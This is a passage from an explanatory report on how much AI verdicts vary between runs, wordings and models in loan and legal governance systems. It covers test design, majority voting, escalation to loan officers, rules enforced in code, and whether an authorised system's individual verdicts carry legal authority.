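| Nothing (exact rerun, same day) | 4% | 0.020 |
| Day | 5% | 0.005 |
| Wording | 10% | 0.030 |
| Model | 18% | 0.070 |
| Case | 44% | 0.200 |

The variance between cases should be large, because different applicants deserve different verdicts, but variance from any other source is unwanted. This bank would gain more from standardising the wording than from reducing the differences between days, and it should not assume that a replacement model will decide the same way.

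Each combination needs at least two runs. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a tester with only one result per combination cannot tell a real effect on one case from luck. The same problem arises when a tester compares models. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty measured agreement among three judge models 100 times, using one judgement from each model each time, and it ranged from 0.167 to 1.

More elaborate statistical models can also distinguish a wording that leads to harsher judgements in every case from one that affects only certain cases, provided every case is tested with the same set of wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026) instead treats rewordings as specific to each test item and splits the variance into items, rewordings within an item, and runs. This measures how much wording matters but not whether one wording is generally harsher.

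The versions in a rewording test should differ only in wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to keep the same task or marking criteria, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. For a loan decision, a lawyer or credit officer should also confirm that the rewording has not changed any fact or rule.

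Because outcomes vary between runs, two wordings of a judge's instructions would disagree on some prompts even if the change in wording had no effect. *Behind Aggregate Scores* corrects for this by rerunning each version unchanged and subtracting the average of the two rerun disagreement rates from the rate between versions. When the instructions put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. Rerunning the two versions unchanged gave different outcomes on 21.2% and 19.3% of prompts, an average of about 20.2%. That leaves an excess of 6.7 points, so most of the apparent effect of the new instructions was ordinary variation between runs.

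For a single case with two possible verdicts, this excess equals the square of the difference between the two approval rates. An important change can therefore produce only a small excess. If one wording leads to approval 90% of the time and another 70%, the excess is only 0.04, even though the applicant's risk of refusal triples from 10% to 30%. Testers should also report the approval rate under each wording.

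### More runs or more cases?

Suppose a bank wants to know how often its system reaches the correct verdict. The variance of the measured rate has two parts:

variance = (B + W/R) / N

N is the number of cases and R is the number of runs per case. B is the variance across cases in the chance of a correct verdict, and W is the average variance between runs on the same case. Adding runs reduces only W/R, while adding cases reduces the whole expression. The table assumes that B is 0.16 and W is 0.04, which corresponds to a system that is right about 72% of the time and has a flip rate of 8%.

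| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, one run each | 50 | 6.3 points |
| 50 cases, ten runs each | 500 | 5.7 points |
| 500 cases, one run each | 500 | 2.0 points |

Running the same 50 cases ten times as often barely improves the estimate, because the extra runs cannot show how the system treats applicants outside the set. Treating the 500 runs on 50 cases as 500 independent results would give a standard error of 2.0 points. That is far too small for a claim about new applicants, and too large for a claim about those 50 cases alone, where only the runs add uncertainty and the standard error is 0.9 points.

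Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Pooling all the runs gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the problems tested. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval for new problems by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. To avoid the pooling error, the tester can estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing cases at random, each with all its runs, and recalculating the result.

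Programming problems may understate the value of repeating runs, because most models solved a given problem either every time or never. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated data to decide whether stock returns were predictable. Variation between runs on the same data accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance in a single decision, depending on the model.

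The balance between cases and runs also depends on cost, since experts have to prepare each new case and agree on its correct verdict. Zhou, Wen and colleagues derive the most economical number of runs per case as √(W × c_case / (B × c_run)), where c_case is the cost of preparing a case and c_run is the cost of a run. With the values above, and a case that costs 50 times as much as a run, the formula gives about 3.5 runs per case. They recommend estimating B and W from a pilot with two or three runs per case. This formula is for measuring an average. To show that one applicant's verdict is stable, the bank still needs the 59 or more runs calculated earlier.

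A pilot may not show how many runs a test needs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examined how many brands models name when asked for recommendations, and calculated how many runs would reliably distinguish one prompt from another. One or two runs were enough when the prompts asked different questions. For five wordings of a single question put to one model, the best estimate was 56 runs, but the plausible range started at 19 and had no upper limit. The wordings may have had no real differences for extra runs to detect.

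Adding more cases cannot make up for testing only one model, either. Anand shows that when a single judge model scores a set of systems, more test items improve the reliability of the scores only up to a limit, because that judge may favour particular systems. On one benchmark, two judges with 30 items each were as reliable as one judge with 77. A bank that may have to change its supplier should therefore include the likely replacement in the test from the start.

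### When to repeat the test

Han argues that an organisation should renew a system's authority to decide whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the available settings change, instead of waiting for a scheduled review. The bank can keep a fixed set of cases, save the current system's verdict counts on them, and rerun them after each update. It should add some old decisions from its archive, including a few that were close to a cut-off, and run each several times, because a single mismatch may be due to chance.

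The number of runs limits how small a change the bank can detect. Suppose an application was approved in all ten runs before an update and is run ten more times afterwards. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two sets of counts, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if approvals fell to five or fewer. Six approvals would not be enough, though the bank would have good reason to run that application again.

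## Should a governance system give one fixed answer or show its disagreement?

A governance system can give the applicant one official verdict and also record how often other runs disagreed. The choice matters most in close cases. Suppose a bank's tests show that its system approves a certain application in 55% of runs and refuses it in 45%. The bank could fix the settings so that every run returns the same verdict, take a vote over several runs, pass the application to a loan officer, or move part of the decision into ordinary code. These options solve different problems, and none guarantees a correct verdict.

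### The case for one fixed answer

A fixed system treats two applicants with identical files alike, while one that samples its tokens may approve one applicant and refuse the other for no reason the bank could give. But a fixed system guarantees equal treatment only when the text is identical. Shimao and colleagues found that rewording alone changed the recommendations of their fully repeatable committees.

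A fixed system also makes audits and appeals simpler. An examiner who reruns it gets the original verdict, as long as the bank has kept the model and the records. If an applicant proves that a missed payment never happened, the bank can correct the file and run it once. With a sampled system, the bank would need to run both the original and corrected files many times.

A fixed answer also means that applicants gain nothing by asking again. If each try has a chance q of approval, the chance of at least one approval in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue against fixed outputs in safety tests. A harmful answer with a 1% chance per try has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 tries, and a tester who looks at one fixed answer may never see it. For loans, the same formula gives a reason to fix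 outputs. An applicant with a 10% chance per try would have a 41% chance of approval within five tries and 65% within ten, so persistent applicants would do better than those who accept the first refusal.

Fixing the output stops people from gaining by resubmitting an identical file, but they can still gain by rewording it or adding arguments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions behind two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and affirmative action. Both models reversed their answers every time they received standard counterarguments. A procedural rule may work better than a technical one. The bank could let the first verdict stand unless the applicant brings new evidence, which would make the decision final even if the model is not deterministic.

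### What a fixed answer can hide

A system that gives one fixed answer returns "refuse" whether 99% or 51% of sampled runs would produce that answer, so a loan officer who sees only the verdict cannot tell these cases apart.

The fixed verdict can be the less common one, because taking the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable verdict. Suppose an assessment begins with "Although" in 40% of sampled runs, "The" in 30% and "This" in 30%. If the model always refuses after "Although" and always approves after the other two, it approves in 60% of sampled runs. At temperature zero, however, it always begins with "Although" and refuses.

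Joshi and colleagues report many inputs where the temperature-zero answer was wrong but most sampled answers were right. They accept fixed outputs for debugging, regression tests and some audits, but oppose them as the normal way to run or evaluate a model. Their evidence is weaker than their argument because their classification tests compare one temperature-zero answer with a majority vote over many sampled answers, which gives the sampled method more attempts as well as more randomness. A fairer test would also give the fixed method several attempts, for example with a set of wordings chosen in advance.

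The reasoning tests are more lenient still, because they count a problem as solved if any of 16 sampled attempts is right. One of the three test sets consists of yes/no questions, on which 16 random guesses would include the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. A loan applicant gets only one verdict, and nobody picks the right one from 16 attempts. Some of the figures may not be measurements. The caption of the main table of reasoning results refers to "simulated values", the one for harmful answers mentions "our simulations", and an accuracy chart is marked "Placeholder". One fixed run cannot show what other runs would have returned, but these experiments don't reliably show how much disagreement it leaves out. Ayyagari's repeated gradings are better evidence that close verdicts are common among unstable cases.

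Joshi and colleagues propose "distributional reproducibility" as an alternative goal, where the proportions of different outputs stay stable even though single outputs vary. A bank could use this to monitor its system, because a shift from 55% to 40% approvals across repeated runs on the same file would show that the system had changed. But an applicant gets only one run, so stable proportions don't make the verdict less arbitrary.

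### Can token probabilities reveal ambiguity?

Lawyers have debated how to tell whether a model's answer is close. In a case about a robber who held a cashier at gunpoint, Judge Kevin Newsom asked each of three models ten times what "physically restrained" means. He reasoned that answers are more likely to be correct when they share a common core.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, reject that inference. They asked two models, ten times each, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", a question Newsom had asked in an earlier case. Eight of GPT-4's answers were a clear yes and two leaned towards yes, while all ten from Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no. Anyone who repeated the question on only one model would have thought the matter settled. A standard chat window makes this worse by showing one answer at a time,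 so they recommend software that displays many answers side by side.

The law professor Jonathan Choi has a different objection to repeated prompts, which is that the spread of sampled answers depends on the temperature. Scher (2025) adopts this objection in *Beyond Words*. Choi instead reads the token probabilities directly, which the temperature setting does not affect. The objection is sound for measuring the model's uncertainty, but a bank that always uses one temperature also needs to know how often verdicts vary at that setting.

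Scher tested a version of Choi's method on eight decisions of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Scher gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 paraphrases of each legal question, and the model answered each paraphrase with a number from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). For each paraphrase, Scher averaged the five most probable numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Scher took averages near 0 or 100 to mean that the text was clear, and averages near the middle to mean that it was ambiguous.

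The model's finding matched the court majority's in only four of the eight cases, and two of those matches are misleading. In a tax case, both treated the text as clear but read it differently. The court held that a phrase about the date of death clearly applied to one verb, while the model rated it almost certain that the phrase applied to two. In a case about whether Amazon had to pay workers for time in security queues, the court found the law ambiguous and the model's average score was 66. But the scores clustered near 0, 50 and 100 depending on the paraphrase, so the average came partly from confident answers in opposite directions. The model and the court disagreed in a third case, where the court found the term "farming activity" ambiguous but the model's average was 98.

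Token probabilities are better than repeated prompts at showing how close a model was to a different verdict on one exact text, because they involve no sampling error. They don't show whether the law is ambiguous or how the model would respond to different wording. They can also mislead when a system writes out its reasoning before the verdict, since the probability of the final word depends on that reasoning. The reasoning could lead to approval in one run and refusal in another, with the final word's probability near 1 both times. Only repeated complete runs would reveal that disagreement.

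### Majority voting

A bank that runs its system several times can return the most common verdict. With two possible verdicts and five independent runs, the chance that a verdict with probability p wins the vote is:

p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p) + 10p^3(1 − p)^2

For p = 0.9 this is 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073, or 0.991.

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | Wins a vote of 5 | Wins a vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
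| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% |

Voting helps most where the verdict was already fairly stable. In the 90% case, replacing single runs with votes of five cuts the chance that two results disagree from 18% to 1.7%. In the 55% case, the chance falls only from 49.5% to 48.3%, and the bank would need more than 500 runs per vote for the usual verdict to win 99% of the time. A vote that large would be nearly as repeatable as a fixed run, and would hide just as much disagreement unless the bank reported the count. A unanimous vote of five doesn't prove that a case is clear, since the 55% case produces one about 7% of the time.

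The bank also needs a rule for ties. When the number of runs is even, Joshi and colleagues' formula for voting counts a tie as a correct answer, which overstates the method's accuracy. Five runs can also tie when there are three permitted verdicts, for instance with two approvals, two referrals and one denial. Referring tied cases to a person is a natural choice.

A larger problem is that voting amplifies errors that the runs share. If the correct verdict is refusal but the system approves in 90% of runs, a vote of five will approve 99% of the time. The token draws may be independent, but an outdated policy in the prompt or a misread payslip affects all five runs. In the trampoline test, ten more answers from Gemini would almost certainly have leaned the same way. Voting across different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three models were mostly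 unstable on different legal questions, which is encouraging but does not show that their errors differed. Voting also did little to improve accuracy in Mehta's tests of question-answering agents.

### Sending disputed cases to a person

A governance system can also use disagreement to decide which cases a person should handle. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes GOVLLM, an open-source system that monitors whether a model's outputs comply with rules such as the EU AI Act and data-protection law. Several judge models score each output from 0 to 1 on each criterion. If the spread of their scores reaches a set threshold, the system sends the case to a person, on the theory that disagreement means the rule is ambiguous in that case.

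Dussert leaves testing that theory to future work, and the judge models were weak. On 49 annotated cases, four small models agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. The lower figure is about what guessing would achieve on yes/no questions. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by as much as 25 points. Judges this unreliable may disagree because the models are poor rather than because the rule is unclear, and they may agree because they make the same mistake.

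A bank could instead use repeated runs of its own system. The table shows how often a case would go to a loan officer after five runs under two rules.

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | Unless all five agree | Unless at least four agree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 41% | 8% |
| 55% | 93% | 61% |

Requiring unanimity catches nearly all close cases, but it also sends officers many cases that the system usually decides the same way. The looser rule saves work but lets the system decide 39% of the cases in which it favours one verdict only 55% of the time, and about a third of those get the less common verdict. The right rule depends on how many close cases the bank receives and how much harm a wrong verdict would cause. Neither rule catches an error that the system repeats in every run, so the bank should also send officers a random sample of the unanimous cases.

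Escalation works only if the officer makes a fresh decision. Nielsen and colleagues warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's judgement. They cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced the sentences chosen by judges and students at least as much as precedent did. An officer should therefore read the file and reach a provisional view before seeing how the runs voted. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that people will turn to models mainly in hard cases, where models may be most likely to fail. Escalated cases are often hard, so an officer who asks another chatbot for help may undo the benefit of escalation.

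### Deciding checkable rules in code

Some parts of a decision need not vary. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) describes a system that turns business questions into database queries. Before a query runs, ordinary code checks it against rules, such as which records the user may see. If the query breaks a rule, the code returns a list of faults and the model gets up to three chances to fix them. Pillai ran four models three times each on 40 standard and 40 deliberately difficult questions about US vehicle-safety data. No run breached the access rules or the required filters.

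The perfect score on those rules was close to guaranteed, because the checks that corrected the queries also scored them. Pillai's comparison systems never received the access rules, so the experiment does not separate the effect of enforcing a rule from the effect of telling the model about it. On the main set of business questions, only nine of the 82 queries needed any revision, which suggests that the model usually followed a rule once it had it. The code was there to catch the rest, and that guarantee may justify the extra checks when the rule is a legal limit on lending.

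The parts that Pillai left to the models' judgement still varied or failed. The system was supposed to refuse questions that asked for a measure the company had never defined. But when asked for a year-on-year change, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs, another example of an error that repeats perfectly. Llama 3.3, the weakest model, never broke an access rule but got only about 25% of the difficult queries right.

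In a loan system, code can apply a debt limit of 45% of income the same way every time, but it can't guarantee that the model read the income correctly from a payslip, or settle whether irregular freelance earnings should count. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment" for constitutional cases, in which judgement removed from one stage of a decision reappears at another. This also applies to lending rules, because whoever sets the 45% limit has judged where the line should fall. But the bank can publish that limit and an applicant can check it, which is harder to do with a judgement made inside a model.

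### Are people more consistent?

Without the system, a loan officer would decide, so the bank needs to know how consistent officers are. Studies of judges and the public show plenty of disagreement. In three of Scher's eight cases, the judges themselves split over whether the text was ambiguous. These were appeals about disputed wording, so they overstate how often judges disagree in routine cases. Choi asked eight models and 1,007 people about the ordinary meaning of words. Scher reports an agreement coefficient of 0.285 among the people and 0.051 among the models, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. People agreed with one another more than the models did, but the difference was small in absolute terms.

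Both findings compare different people, so the equivalent for an AI system is replacing one model with another, not rerunning the same one. The human equivalent of a rerun would be giving an officer the same file twice, far enough apart that the officer has forgotten it, and neither study did this. The sentencing experiment comes closer, because it shows that an irrelevant number can change a judge's decision, much as irrelevant wording can change a model's. None of this shows whether a flip rate of 5% is better or worse than a loan officer's.

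Even a good human benchmark would not settle what standard to apply. Coan and Surden argue that choosing between models and people requires comparing the two, and that the choice depends on the task. Human performance can be a low standard, as in a study cited by Nielsen and colleagues in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool for predicting reoffending. But if one model replaces many officers, its errors are distributed differently from theirs, even when the average error rate is the same.

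Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 20% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of sound applicants are refused by all three. If the banks use the same fixed model with the same instructions and files, all three refuse the same 20%. This is a realistic concern, since Han found that two underwriting systems handled most automated US mortgage decisions. Sampling a new answer at each bank would help applicants with borderline cases, but not those the model refuses every time. Refused applicants would have a better second chance if the banks used different models or policies.

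A single model is also much easier to test for consistency than a staff of officers, because a bank can run 60 files through it ten times overnight. Correcting the model once also changes every later decision. It is therefore reasonable to require the model to be at least as consistent as people, but the bank should aim higher. The bank should also check whether the model's errors repeatedly affect the same kinds of applicant.

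### Does authorising a system authorise each verdict?

For public bodies, a varying verdict also raises a question of legal authority. Startari (2026), in *Delegation to a Probability Distribution*, imagines an immigration authority that lawfully adopts an AI system. Two runs on the same file follow the approved procedure, but one grants the application and the other rejects it. Startari argues that approving the procedure does not by itself make either verdict the authority's decision, because the approval gives no basis for choosing one run over the other. The problem does not arise if the runs differ only in wording, or if another legal rule already determines which verdict counts.

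One objection is that the law already tolerates chance. A legislature can have 100 licences awarded by lottery among 1,000 equally qualified applicants. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has argued that an agency may sometimes choose arbitrarily when no reason favours either option. Startari accepts both points, but notes that the rules of a lawful lottery specify who is eligible and make the draw decisive. A law that requires an authority to apply eligibility rules does not authorise it to draw lots between approval and rejection.

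Another objection is that a human official might also have decided the case differently, yet the decision is still valid. Startari answers by citing the legal scholar McCann, who denies that random variation in an algorithm's output is a form of discretion. Officials choose for reasons that a court can examine, and a random draw provides none. This reply is persuasive in principle, but it assumes that officials' stated reasons drive their decisions, which the sentencing experiment gives some cause to doubt. An official's decision may be valid mainly because the law assigns it to that office, and a legislature could give a system's first run the same status.

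Startari lists several ways to close the gap, including fixed decoding, a lawful lottery, a set rule for combining repeated runs, and an independent decision by an official. Each identifies in advance which output counts, which gives that output authority but doesn't justify it. For example, if the temperature-zero run were official and it refused an application, the refusal would stand even if 60% of sampled runs approved, and the applicant would still be entitled to ask why the refusal was right.

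The organisation also has to decide who sees the disagreement. An officer who hears an appeal should know whether the runs split three to two or were unanimous, because a close split is a reason to review the case more closely. The applicant also has a claim to this information, since it may be grounds for an appeal. But an applicant who sees five refusals out of five may give up on a good appeal because, as Nielsen and colleagues note, many people take a model's consistency as a sign that it is correct.
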